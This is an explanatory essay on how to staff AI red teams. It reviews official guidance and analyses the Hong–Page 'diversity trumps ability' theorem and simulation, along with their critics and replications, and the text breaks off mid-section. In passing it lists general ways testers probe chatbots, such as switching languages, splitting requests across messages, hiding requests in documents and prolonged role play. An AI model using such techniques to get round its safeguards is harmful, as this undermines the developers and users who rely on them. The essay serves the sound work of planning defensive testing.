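# Team Diversity and Problem Discovery: What the Research Implies for Staffing AI Red Teams

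## The claim that diverse red teams find more failures

An AI red team is a group of people or AI systems that looks for failures in an AI system before others encounter or exploit them. A failure is an output or action that the developer or the people affected would want to prevent, such as a leaked home address, a wrong drug dose, or a slur in a language that nobody on the developer's staff reads. Developers and official bodies often recommend staffing red teams with a diverse group of people, on the grounds that they will find more failures than a uniform group.

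*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, using independent evaluators who played the attacker. AI developers took it up much later. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

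Most red team members have been security professionals or ordinary users. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report based on interviews and a literature survey, traces the professionals' methods to military and cybersecurity practice and describes how technology companies enrolled users to help evaluate their systems. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists four similar arrangements: testing by members of the public, by specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity, by both together, or by people working alongside a generative AI system. NIST thinks public testing works better with large groups. It also advises developers to check that the testers did not help build the model.

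### How red teaming differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form as a static dataset, mostly of single questions with single answers, that evaluators use to compare models. The questions stay the same no matter who runs the benchmark, so two laboratories that test the same model under the same settings should get nearly the same score.

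When a red team starts work, nobody knows how many failures the system has or where they are, and the testers decide for themselves what to try. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model for a week and find different failures without either having made a mistake. If a team reports no failures in advice to pregnant patients, for example, the model may give sound advice on that subject, or the team may not have tested it.

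More testing narrows this gap but cannot close it. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, borrow an argument from the philosophy of software. The number of routes through a program grows exponentially with its branching points, so thirty yes-or-no branches allow more than a billion routes. Testers can run only a sample. To infer the whole program's reliability from that sample, they must assume how the errors are distributed, which they do not know. Spelda and Stritecky apply the same reasoning to language models, where testing a limited set of responses cannot guarantee good behaviour on all future requests.

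Staffing matters because a red team's sample of a system's behaviour is not random. It depends on what the team's members know, what they suspect and what they find worth trying, so the number of failures they find is not a failure rate. Schwartz and colleagues therefore assign red teaming to identifying failures and field testing to establishing how often they occur in regular use.

### What official guidance and researchers recommend

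The most quoted official wording is in an appendix to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1). NIST first relates the quality of red-teaming results to the team's background and expertise. It then states that "demographically and interdisciplinarily diverse" teams "can be used to identify flaws" across the many different settings where people will use generative AI. For best results, it adds, teams should show expertise in the domain and awareness of the setting's social and cultural aspects.

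NIST's wording is weaker than the usual claim, since "can be used to identify flaws" is true of almost any red team. NIST does not say that a diverse team finds more flaws than a uniform team of the same size, or than a team of the strongest testers available, and the passage cites no experiment. It also groups demographic and disciplinary differences in one phrase, as though the case for each were the same.

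The status of this wording has been uncertain since July 2025, when the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that NIST remove misinformation, climate change, and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework. The recommendation does not name AI 600-1, a companion to that 2023 framework. In June 2026, NIST's web page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announced a revision and still listed AI 600-1, with no notice of withdrawal. In August, the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) described the revised version as "in progress" and cited the White House request. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still linked to the framework after an update on 30 September 2026. The sentence about diverse red teams therefore remained in NIST's voluntary guidance more than a year after the request.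 It is unclear whether NIST will treat "demographically diverse" as a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion; its decision will determine what the guidance recommends but will have no bearing on whether the recommendation is correct.

European rules approach staffing through competence. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is one way, though not the only one, for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and treats evaluation as integral throughout a model's life. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, offers companies a template called *Safety Security Framework* (2025), an earlier version of which followed a draft of the code. The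 template's standards for evaluations include the heading "Qualified model evaluation teams". A qualified team may still lack variety, since five chemists with the same training may all be qualified to test a model for chemical risks but try the same things.

Researchers tend to argue for diverse red teams in terms of professions. Majumdar and colleagues say that technical staff are best placed to find weaknesses in the model, policy experts to find conflicts with regulation, ethicists to raise questions of values, and domain specialists to judge what would happen in real use. They add that most employees who serve as red teamers have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters, and that most testing is in English only. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Supports NIST Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* summarises a white paper from an expert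 workshop, which calls diversity of backgrounds and expertise only "an important consideration".

All this is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about what people in each profession know. Majumdar and colleagues do not count the failures that lawyers found and engineers missed. Everyday experience inside companies cannot easily provide this evidence either, because teams differ in much besides their members. For example, *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) points to organisational factors that hinder red teaming in practice, and a varied team in a badly run programme may well find fewer failures than a uniform team in a good one.

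Some arguments for diversity concern legitimacy rather than detection. Spelda and Stritecky criticise AI security practices for shortcomings in diversity and participation, and part of their complaint is that a private company decides what counts as safe for people who had no say. That argument could be right even if a broader team found no additional failures, so it needs its own defence.

### Three claims in one

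The advice to hire a diverse red team usually runs together three claims:

- Different people find different failures.
- A team that an employer chooses for difference finds more than a team of the best individuals.
- Demographic diversity is a good stand-in for cognitive diversity.

Cognitive diversity is difference in how team members represent a problem and search for answers. When a chatbot refuses a request, for example, one tester may think it is filtering certain words and try misspellings and translations. Another may think it is judging the speaker's purpose and spend twenty messages making that purpose look innocent. The two testers may have the same degree, age and nationality. Demographic diversity is difference in attributes such as age, gender, ethnicity or nationality, and job-related diversity is difference in profession, training, function or work experience. Much of the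 appeal of these two kinds is that an employer can identify them from a form, whereas it can observe cognitive diversity only when people work.

To compare teams one also needs a few terms for results. A tester's ability is how well that person does alone, which in testing means the share of existing failures that he or she finds. Coverage is the share that at least one member of the team finds. Overlap is the set of failures that two testers both find, and a new member's added finds are the failures which that person finds and the rest of the team misses. For two testers A and B,

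team total = A's finds + B's finds − overlap,

and coverage is the team total divided by the number of failures that exist.

If a system has 40 failures and a tester finds ten of them, that tester's ability is 25%. The employer can add one of two candidates, each of whom would also find ten. The first candidate would find nine of the same failures as the tester, and the second only two.

| Second tester | Finds alone | Overlap | Added finds | Team total | Coverage |
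|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally able, similar | 10 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 27.5% |
| Equally able, different | 10 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 45% |
| Less able, different | 3 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 32.5% |

The two candidates who find ten failures have identical ability and would get the same score on a hiring test taken alone, but one adds a single failure to the team's count and the other adds eight. In real red teaming, nobody knows the total number of failures, which is 40 in this example, so nobody can calculate coverage. The two teams can still be compared because the total is the same for both, so 18 is 64% more than 11 however many failures exist. However, the count treats every failure as equally serious, and finding one route to mass harm could matter more than finding eight embarrassing jokes.

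The number of failures a person adds to a team's total depends on the rest of the team. The candidate who adds one failure to this team might add nine to a team that searches differently, so it makes little sense to call an individual "diverse" without asking who else is on the team.

In the last row of the table, the less able candidate finds none of the same failures as the first tester but still adds only three. That is more than the strong candidate who duplicates the first tester's work adds, and far fewer than the strong candidate who does not. So the claim that different people find different failures does not establish that difference matters more than ability. Which matters more depends on how much the most able testers' findings overlap, an empirical question for each system and pool of testers. The best-known support for preferring difference to ability is a theorem and simulation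 by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, which holds only under particular conditions.

The claim about demographic diversity also assumes that people who differ demographically tend to think differently, and that people who think differently tend to find different failures. If both relationships are weak, the combined one is weaker still. For example, if each had an invented correlation of 0.3, and demographic difference worked only through thinking, the correlation between demographic difference and different finds would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. But demographic diversity can also help when testers think alike. A tester who grew up speaking Yoruba can spot an insult in Yoruba that a monolingual English speaker would miss, even if both search in the same way. The useful difference here is knowledge of a language, which tends to go with nationality or ethnicity but which an employer can also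 ask about directly.

### Solving one problem and collecting many

In research on groups, "performance" can mean two different things. In joint problem solving, the team works towards one answer, such as a design or a forecast, and performance is the quality of that answer. Red teaming is mostly pooled search, in which members look for separate items and someone merges their lists.

Differences between team members help the two tasks in different ways. Suppose two engineers each propose a design, one worth 80 points and the other 70. If the team simply picks the better design, the second engineer has contributed nothing, however original the weaker one was. Differences help in such a task when members build on each other's work, for instance when the second engineer sees an improvement to the 80-point design that the first had missed. In pooled search, each failure that only one person finds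 adds to the total, even if the testers never meet.

Disagreement and poor communication also do less harm in pooled search. Members of a group that must settle on one answer have to understand each other's reasons and choose among them, and a confident member who is wrong can make the result worse than the best member would have reached alone. In pooled search, a weak tester cannot erase the failures that a colleague has already recorded, but the team still pays the tester's wages and spends hours checking reports that turn out to be duplicates or not failures.

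A study of management teams that finds no benefit from diversity is poor evidence that varied testers are useless, because friction in meetings may have cancelled out a real difference in ideas. A mathematical result about groups that solve a problem in turns also does not show how many distinct failures the same people would find separately. Actual red teams do some separate searching and some joint problem solving. In the combined arrangement that NIST describes, members of the public write prompts, which experts may modify or verify. The public's prompts are a pooled search, and an expert who turns a half-working prompt into a serious attack is solving a problem jointly with its author.

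## The Hong–Page theorem and what it proves

Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem concerns joint problem solving. Their 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reports that a team picked at random from a diverse population of intelligent agents outperforms a team of the best performers. In his 2007 book *The Difference*, Page wrote that the claim was true "just as 1+1=2 is true". He also argued that employers picking two hundred people from thousands of smart applicants should "seek out difference" and not necessarily take those who rank highest on a crude score.

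In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson quotes both statements and rejects them. She notes that NASA and the US Geological Survey, among others, have cited Page's work on diversity. Her critique started a long dispute. Both sides accept that the theorem follows from its premises once one missing assumption is added, but they disagree about whether those premises resemble any choice an employer could face.

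### The model and its assumptions

An agent in the theorem is a rule for improving a solution, not a person. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* describes two ways agents differ in Hong and Page's framework. An agent's perspective is how it represents the possible solutions, and its heuristic is how it searches through them. Both are forms of cognitive diversity, and the model does not represent age, gender or nationality. The theorem itself uses only where an agent's search ends from each starting point.

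Formally, there is a finite set X of possible solutions and a function V that gives each solution a value. Exactly one solution has the highest value. An agent φ starts from a solution x and ends at a solution φ(x), under two conditions:

V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) and φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).

The inequality means that an agent never makes a solution worse, and the equation means that an agent that has finished searching gains nothing by searching again. An agent's ability is the average value it reaches over all starting points. Team members take turns. When one gets stuck, another continues from the same point, and the team stops when no member can move.

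Hong and Page then assume three things about the pool of agents:

- No agent always succeeds. Each one misses the best solution from at least one starting point.
- Someone can always move on. From every solution except the best, at least one agent moves to a different solution.
- One agent is uniquely best, with a higher average than any other.

Álvaro Romaniega's *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives a small example, with four solutions and three agents, that meets all these conditions.

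| Starting solution | Value | Agent 1 ends at | Agent 2 ends at | Agent 3 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

Agent 1 is the most able but gets stuck at b. Agent 2 can move from b to c, and Agent 1 can then finish at d, so together they reach the best solution from every starting point. Agent 3 has the same ability as Agent 2 but adds nothing to Agent 1, because it also gets stuck at b.

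In this example, a group can achieve a higher average value than the best agent, Agent 1, without including it. Agents 2 and 3 together end at c when they start from a, b or c, which gives them an average of 13/16, compared with Agent 1's 12/16. Romaniega states that a group without Agent 1 cannot outperform it, which is a mistake if performance means average value.

### The conclusion and its proof

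To compare teams, Hong and Page draw agents at random from the pool, with replacement, and every agent has some chance of being picked at each draw. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are whole numbers N1 and N, with N ≥ N1, such that N1 agents drawn at random jointly outperform the N1 best individuals among N agents drawn at random.

Thompson explains the proof with a die. In the example, the pool has six agents, one for each face, and Agent 1 is the best.

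1. Throw the die fifty times and put the agent for each throw into Group A. The group almost certainly includes all six agents, since the chance that any face fails to appear is about 0.07%.
2. Throw the die 10,000 times and put the fifty best agents from those throws into Group B. Agent 1 should come up about 1,667 times, and no other agent is as good, so Group B almost certainly consists of fifty copies of Agent 1.
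3. Compare the groups. Group A always reaches the best solution, because one of the six agents can move on from any other point, each move raises the value, and the number of solutions is finite. Fifty copies of Agent 1 achieve only what one copy achieves, because repeating a search gains nothing, and one copy sometimes fails. Group A therefore does better.

With more throws, both "almost certainly" statements come as close to certainty as one likes, which is how the theorem arrives at probability one.

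Calling Group A "random" is misleading because it contains every agent in the pool, including the best one, rather than a sample. It also contains some duplicates. Group B is fifty copies of the best agent.

### Thompson's objections

The theorem was false as Hong and Page published it. The proof requires each move to reach a better solution, but they assumed only that some agent can move to a different one. Thompson constructs a case with four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. Agent 1 can get from a to d but cannot leave b or c. Agent 2 moves from b to c, and Agent 3 moves from c to b. Some agent can move from a, b or c, as the assumption requires, but a team that starts at b or c alternates between those two equally good solutions and never reaches d. All three agents together do only as well as Agent 1 alone, so no random group can outperform Agent 1. The theorem becomes true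 if every solution has a different value.

Thompson considers the corrected theorem trivial. By assumption, the whole pool always succeeds and the best agent sometimes fails, so the pool does better than the best agent. Every theorem follows from its premises, but in an interesting one it takes some work to see how. Here the only step that takes work is showing that enough random draws from the pool will include every kind of agent, just as enough throws of a die will produce every face.

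Thompson's most important objection for hiring is that the theorem relies on clones. The proof generally requires N1 and N to be much larger than the pool. Drawing fifty agents from a pool of six requires unlimited copies of each agent, but an employer cannot hire fifty people from six applicants. Thompson points out that the theorem gives no information about teams smaller than the whole pool, which are the only teams a selective employer hires. The copies also behave unlike people, since ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would all paint the same wall, while ten human painters would probably divide up the house.

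Hong and Page illustrated their result with hiring. In a passage that Romaniega quotes, an organisation tests 1,000 applicants, who score between 60% and 90%. It can hire the top scorer, the next 20 highest scorers, or 20 applicants at random. Hong and Page write that they provide conditions under which the random 20 are better than the high-scoring 20. Romaniega shows that the theorem instead compares the single best applicant with a group large enough to include whoever is needed to beat that applicant. If every draw were equally likely to produce any of the 1,000 applicants, obtaining two particular people would take 1,500 draws on average, and obtaining everyone at least once would take about 7,500.

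### The replies from Page and Kuehn

Page replied in a 2015 letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, which had published Thompson's article. According to Romaniega, who quotes the letter, Page called her counterexample erroneous because it violated a condition in his book that some problem solvers can find a better solution from any solution short of the best. Romaniega objects that the book says only that no such solution is a "local optimum" for every problem solver. Whether this excludes the counterexample depends on what "local optimum" means. The term ordinarily means a point from which one cannot improve, and in that sense Page's condition does exclude the counterexample. But the formal assumption in the 2004 paper requires only a move to a different solution, and under that assumption Thompson is right.

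Page gave a fuller and more conciliatory reply, "Ability Can Trump Diversity (It also may not)", which appears beneath The College Fix's article *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*. He admits that he and Hong left out the assumption that no two solutions have the same value, but he considers the omission harmless because exact ties have zero probability when values are random. He also calls the theorem's conditions "rather strong", since they must guarantee that the random group always wins.

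Page gives two reasons for proving such an extreme result. One is to find out whether a random group could beat a group of the best. The other is that outcomes often vary continuously, so a small region where the random group always wins probably lies within a much larger region where it usually wins. He cites the paper's computer simulation as evidence, but Thompson attributes its results to randomness rather than diversity. In the same reply, Page says that a group's potential depends on both ability (people with many tools) and diversity (people with distinct tools).

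The argument from continuity is reasonable but limited by itself. In the theorem's extreme case, the team of the best performers consists of copies of one agent, so the argument extends only to cases where the best performers are nearly identical. Whether a real shortlist is close to that depends on the applicants.

The economist Daniel Kuehn also treated ties as a technicality in a 2017 defence of Hong and Page. In a passage that Romaniega quotes, Kuehn observes that a shopper who is indifferent between one more apple and one more orange still reaches the cashier. He concludes that a simple tie-breaking rule would repair the theorem. But such a rule would not help the team in Thompson's counterexample. It could make the team settle on b or c, but d is better than both, and no agent can reach d from either.

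The theorem can be repaired by assuming that from every solution short of the best, some agent can reach a strictly better one. Romaniega accepts this repair but thinks it shows that the theorem requires someone who is more able at the point where the others fail. Being different is not enough, since Agents 2 and 3 in Thompson's example differ and achieve nothing by it.

### Romaniega's counterexamples and reversed theorem

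In a paper last revised in January 2025, Romaniega also removes other assumptions to see whether the theorem still holds. One of his counterexamples has two equally good best agents. To illustrate with values that fit his construction, suppose four solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One agent can move only from c to d, and the other can move only from a or b to c. Each averages 0.625 across the four starting points, and any other agents in the pool average less. The two best agents differ, and together they always reach d, so no random group can outperform them. Real test scores contain enough error that an employer can seldom be sure one applicant is uniquely best.

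The theorem also depends on how it treats copies of an agent. If no agent can be picked twice, the team of the best may include every agent that makes the random group succeed. Romaniega remarks that under Hong and Page's assumptions, a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would be no more useful than one. If copies could divide up the work or keep improving each other's solutions, a large enough team of them might succeed too.

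Hong and Page anticipated part of this complaint. They describe the identical best agents as an artefact of the simplified version with finitely many solutions, and say that in the general version the best agents are similar but not necessarily identical. Romaniega answers that the general version assumes that the best agents cluster around the top performer. In both versions, then, the similarity of the best agents comes from the set-up. Page has said that diversity trumps ability because the best problem solvers think alike and get stuck in the same places. That may well be true of some groups of experts, but the theorem provides no evidence for it.

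To show how far the choice of assumptions determines the result, Romaniega proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion, "ability trumps diversity". It involves no clones, and it allows disagreement. If one agent moves the team to a new solution and another moves it straight back, the process stops. He compares two groups:

- In the ability group, nobody ever makes a solution worse. All members know the best answer from certain starting points, and from each of the others exactly one member can make progress.
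- In the diversity group, members can reach better solutions by many more routes, but one member makes one particular solution worse.

The ability group reaches the best solution with probability one. The diversity group has some chance of ending in a deadlock, so its average is lower.

Romaniega does not claim that this theorem has any social content, and reading any into it would be wrong. He gives only one group a member who makes a mistake, and the resulting shortfall could be tiny. The ability group also keeps enough cognitive diversity that someone in it can make progress from any point. The deadlock has little relevance to pooled search.

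### More modest readings

According to the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson, Hong and Page's results show that the principle of always choosing the best individuals is not a conceptual truth, because it fails in at least one model of group problem solving. Many people generalise the principle from cases like his example of a relay team, for which a coach picks the fastest runners. The theorem supports his conclusion, but it does not show how often exceptions to the principle occur or how an employer would recognise one.

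Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) reach a similar position in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, after replicating and analysing Hong and Page's models. They allow that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but conclude that the models "fail to provide reliable evidence of if and when it does so".

A model without clones can at least indicate what the answer might depend on. Geller and Misiurewicz build one in *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023) because they regard the clone-like teams as the "main deficiency" of Hong and Page's model. Their model has n skills, and an agent's strength in each skill is the probability of making progress with it. Any of p skills can be used on a given problem, so problems are harder when p is small. A team fails only if all its attempts with those p skills fail. Two members who each have strength 0.5 in the same skill therefore have a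 joint strength of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The table applies their formula to 20 skills and teams of two. Each member has two skills, and the members share either both skills or neither.

| Team | Success on the hardest problems (p = 1) | Success on the easiest problems (p = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 0.5, same skills | 7.5% | 93.8% |
| Strength 0.5, different skills | 10.0% | 93.8% |
| Strength 0.4, different skills | 8.0% | 87.0% |
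| Strength 0.7, same skills | 9.1% | 99.2% |

The pair with strength 0.4 and different skills does better than the pair with strength 0.5 and the same skills on the hardest problems, but worse on the easiest ones. Greater ability and greater diversity both help in this model, and their relative importance depends on how hard the problem is. Geller and Misiurewicz say they do not know how this applies to real situations.

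They also adapt the model to security, where diversity matters even more because a team must block every line of attack that a hacker uses. Suppose there are 20 possible lines and each of two defenders covers ten, with a 0.7 chance of blocking each one. The defenders stop an attack that uses two random lines about 20% of the time if they cover the same ten, and 49% of the time if their lines don't overlap. A developer that wants to find failures before attackers do similarly needs breadth, although the model assumes that the employer already knows which lines each defender covers.

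### Applying the assumptions to red-team hiring

Hong and Page's theorem is not about pooled search, but we can restate it for a red team. A "solution" is then the list of failures found so far, and its value is the number of failures on it. Each tester takes the list and adds any failures they find, and the best solution is a complete list.

Some of the assumptions then look reasonable. A tester who only adds genuine failures never makes the list worse, and no tester is likely to find everything. Thompson's objection about ties is also no longer persuasive. Many different lists have the same length, but any tester who changes a list makes it longer, so a team cannot return to an earlier list as it does in her counterexample.

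The assumption that the top scorers are clones is much less reasonable. The ten highest scorers among a hundred applicants are ten different people. The failures they find may overlap heavily, especially if they all learned from the same published attacks, but each will probably find something the others miss. Even one tester may find new failures in a second week. A real team of top scorers is therefore stronger than the team of copies that loses in the theorem.

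An employer also has a limited number of applicants and posts, so it cannot keep drawing people until the team includes everyone useful. Suppose a system has 40 failures, numbered 1 to 40, and four people apply for two posts. The table shows two possible applicant pools and the failures each person would find.

| Applicant | Number found alone | Failures found, first pool | Failures found, second pool |
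|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1–20 | 1–20 |
| B | 18 | 1–18 | 21–38 |
| C | 10 | 21–30 | 1–10 |
| D | 10 | 31–40 | 31–40 |
| Total for the best two, A and B | | 20 | 38 |
| Average total for a random pair | | 26 | 26 |

Both pools satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the agents: no applicant finds all 40 failures, the four together do, and A is uniquely best. In both, the theorem correctly implies that all four applicants would find more failures than any number of copies of A. But the employer has only two posts. In the first pool, a random pair finds more on average than the best two, while in the second it finds far fewer. The applicants' individual scores are the same in both pools, so the employer could not use them to tell which pool it had.

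The most demanding assumption is that someone in the pool can always improve on any solution short of the best. For a red team, this means that for every failure, at least one applicant would find it. Nobody can verify that without a complete list of failures, and there are ordinary reasons to doubt it. If no applicant reads Yoruba, for example, no random draw from the pool will include someone who does, and the employer would have to recruit elsewhere.

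The conclusion doesn't need an assumption this strong. Romaniega's shorter proof uses only the best agent and one other agent that can improve on the best agent's result from at least one starting point. For a red team, the equivalent is a second tester who would find at least one failure that the best tester would miss. Almost any second tester would meet this condition, including the next-highest scorer, so it gives an employer no reason to choose someone less able and more different over that person.

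## The Hong–Page simulation on random and structured problems

Hong and Page's computer simulation matches hiring more closely than their theorem does, because each team in the simulation consists of different agents from a pool of more than a thousand, while the theorem depends on copying the best agent. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, treat the simulation as the main evidence that diversity trumps ability and the theorem as a partial explanation of it. The theorem fits the simulation only loosely, because the simulation breaks its assumption that some agent can always improve on a solution that isn't the best. Thompson points out that usually every agent that reaches the second-best solution gets stuck there.

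### How the search works

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, the problem is a ring of 2,000 points. Each point is a possible solution with a random height between 0 and 100, and higher points are better. An agent is an ordered list of three different jump lengths between 1 and 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents.

An agent looks clockwise by the length of its first jump and moves to the point there if it is higher. It then tries its second and third jumps, returns to the first, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher point. Team members search in relay, as in the theorem.

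The table uses invented heights to trace a team of two agents. The first agent has jumps of 1, 4 and 11 and starts at point 1,994, where the height is 52. The second has jumps of 3, 7 and 12.

| Agent | Jump | Point checked | Height there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 11) | 1 | 1,995 | 31 | Stays at 1,994 |
| (1, 4, 11) | 4 | 1,998 | 70 | Moves |
| (1, 4, 11) | 11 | 9 | 88 | Moves, passing the end of the ring |
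| (1, 4, 11) | 1, 4, 11 | 10, 13, 20 | 45, 12, 67 | Stops at point 9 |
| (3, 7, 12) | 3 | 12 | 60 | Stays at 9 |
| (3, 7, 12) | 7 | 16 | 95 | Moves |
| (3, 7, 12) | 12, 3, 7 | 28, 19, 23 | 40, 22, 71 | Stops at point 16 |
| (1, 4, 11) | 1, 4, 11 | 17, 20, 27 | 8, 67, 33 | Cannot move, so the team finishes |

From this starting point, the first agent reaches a height of 88 alone, and the team reaches 95. An agent's ability, as in the theorem, and a team's score are both averages over all starting points.

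### What happens on random heights

Grim and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 random rings. The nine agents with the highest individual scores averaged 92.53 as a team, while nine random agents averaged 94.82. The random team did better in 97.6% of the runs. Wallrich (2022), in *[Re] Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers*, published a further replication with open code in the journal *ReScience C*. The article's full title adds "most of the time". According to Wallrich's submission note, it covers both the original simulation and the extensions by Grim and colleagues.

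The basic result is therefore solid, but the agents in it differ very little in ability. In a run that Hong and Page call representative, the best of the 1,320 agents scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Working alone, the ten best agents averaged 1.5 points more than ten random agents (87.1 against 85.6), but as a team they scored 1.5 points less (93.2 against 94.7). If the strongest applicant for a red team finds five times as many failures as the weakest, this run is a poor guide to what an employer would lose by ignoring ability.

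The random team wins because it has more kinds of jump to try. A team stops when all its jumps lead to lower points, which is less likely with eleven different jumps than with five. The best agents have few different jumps between them. Grim and colleagues list the best nine agents on each of ten random rings. On one ring, six of the nine are the six possible orderings of the jumps 2, 6 and 11, and the other three are orderings of 6, 9 and 11, so the team has only four of the twelve possible jumps. On the other nine rings, the best team has between five and seven, while nine random agents have about eleven on average.

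The simulation thus contains a weaker version of the theorem's clones. It counts (2, 6, 11) and (11, 2, 6) as two agents, so its 1,320 agents have only 220 distinct sets of jumps. An employer would face the same problem if the top nine applicants all knew the same three techniques and differed only in which they tried first.

In their 2022 paper, Reijula and Kuorikoski report that a random team of ten has all twelve jumps in nearly half of cases. They describe its search as exhaustive and argue that it would beat the high-ability team even if that team's jumps suited the task very well. (They also give 13% as the share of random teams that lack more than two jumps, but the arithmetic gives 13% for two or more and about 1% for more than two.) In the model, a team can go on checking points for as long as it likes, so it gives nothing up by searching exhaustively. A red team with two weeks,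 however, must give up one attempt to make another.

### Why the best agents are lucky

On a random ring, the height of one point provides no information about the height of any other. A jump of 4 does well on a particular ring only because some good points happen to lie four places after some mediocre ones. On the first ring that Grim and colleagues list, the nine best agents all have jumps of 4 and 12. On the second and third rings, none of the nine best agents has either jump. Over 100 rings, each of the twelve jumps appears in 20% to 30% of the best agents, close to the 25% expected by chance.

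Grim and colleagues therefore suggest calling these agents the luckiest rather than the best. They reserve the word "expert" for someone whose success carries over to new questions of the same kind. An expert on fuel efficiency who judged the 2016 cars well should also do well with the 2017 cars. Random rings don't allow this kind of expertise, because each new ring is generated independently of the others.

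To create problems on which expertise is possible, they smooth the ring. They give random heights only to points spaced some distance apart, rather than to every point, and join them with straight slopes. The average distance between these points is the smoothing factor. At a factor of 10, a climbing agent can expect the next point to be higher too, which it seldom can on a random ring.

Skill then carries over from one ring to another almost at once. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of the paper by Grim, Singer and colleagues, gives the correlation between agents' scores on one ring and their scores on another equally smooth ring. The table shows these correlations alongside the results for teams of nine with jumps from 1 to 12.

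| Smoothing factor | Correlation between rings | Better team in relay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 0.16 | Random |
| 1 | 0.89 | Random |
| 2 | 0.96 | Random |
| 4 | 0.98 | About equal |
| 6 | 0.98 | Best, slightly |
| 10 | 0.97 | Best |

Above a smoothing factor of about 4, the result reverses and the best nine agents outperform nine random agents. The exact crossover point is uncertain, and the online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* puts it between 5 and 6. The reversal is small. At a factor of 6, the best team scores 0.760 and the random team 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gap less than a fifth of the random team's lead on random rings.

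Grim and colleagues conclude that, with the other settings unchanged, diversity trumps ability only where it is doubtful that the best performers have real expertise. They admit that their figures fit this only roughly. At a smoothing factor of 1, agents' scores on one ring already have a correlation of 0.89 with their scores on the next, which explains almost 80% of the variation, yet the random team still wins. The best agents there are experts by their definition, but nearly all of them include a jump of 1, and a team of them has too few other jumps. So even when a test correctly identifies skilled people, the nine highest scorers can make a weaker team than a random group.

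On smoother rings the best agents become even more alike. At a factor of 10, 97% of them have a jump of 1 and all of them have a jump of 12. A jump of 1 lets an agent climb any slope to its top, and a jump of 12 gives it the best chance of crossing a valley. These agents win despite their similarity because the same two jumps work well on nearly every such ring.

Other jumps can do harm. Grim and colleagues suggest that a jump of 2 may carry an agent over a peak and down the far side, and agents in this model never go back. Pooled search doesn't have this problem, so part of the best team's advantage on smooth rings may come from the rule that everyone works on a single answer.

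### Larger sets of jumps and larger teams

The random team regains its lead when agents can have longer jumps. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best nine agents beat nine random ones if jumps range from 1 to 12, but lose to them if jumps range from 1 to 24. Grim and colleagues offer a rough "rule of three", which is that the random team wins if the longest available jump is at least three times the smoothing factor. Expertise still exists on these rings, but there are more useful jumps to try than the top scorers have between them.

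If jumps stand for methods of testing, red teams have a large and growing set. A tester can vary the language, split a request across several messages, hide it in a document, or play a role for an hour before asking. This is only a weak reason to think that red teams are closer to the cases in which variety wins, because nobody knows how to measure the smoothness of a chatbot's failures, and without that measurement the rule of three can't be applied outside the ring.

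Grim and colleagues also compared teams of three, six and nine, and found that teams of the best agents had the advantage at smaller sizes and random teams at larger ones. Three random agents can have at most nine of the twelve jumps and usually have fewer, so each weak choice does more harm. But the random team's advantage does not keep growing with size. In Hong and Page's simulation, with jumps up to 12 on a random ring, the random team led by 1.97 points when teams had ten members but by only 0.94 when they had twenty. The extra ten members gave the random team almost no new jumps, while they gave the best team jumps that its first ten members lacked.

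### Relay, simultaneous search and mixed teams

Grim and colleagues found that letting agents search at the same time makes a large difference to the results. Hong and Page had also tried this and thought it made no difference. In Grim and colleagues' "tournament", all members search from the same point, and the highest point anyone finds is where everyone starts the next round. This helps random teams so much that the best team loses most of its advantage on smooth rings, provided the longest jump is more than 10. Nine similar agents that start from the same point tend to reach similar points, and the team keeps only one of them.

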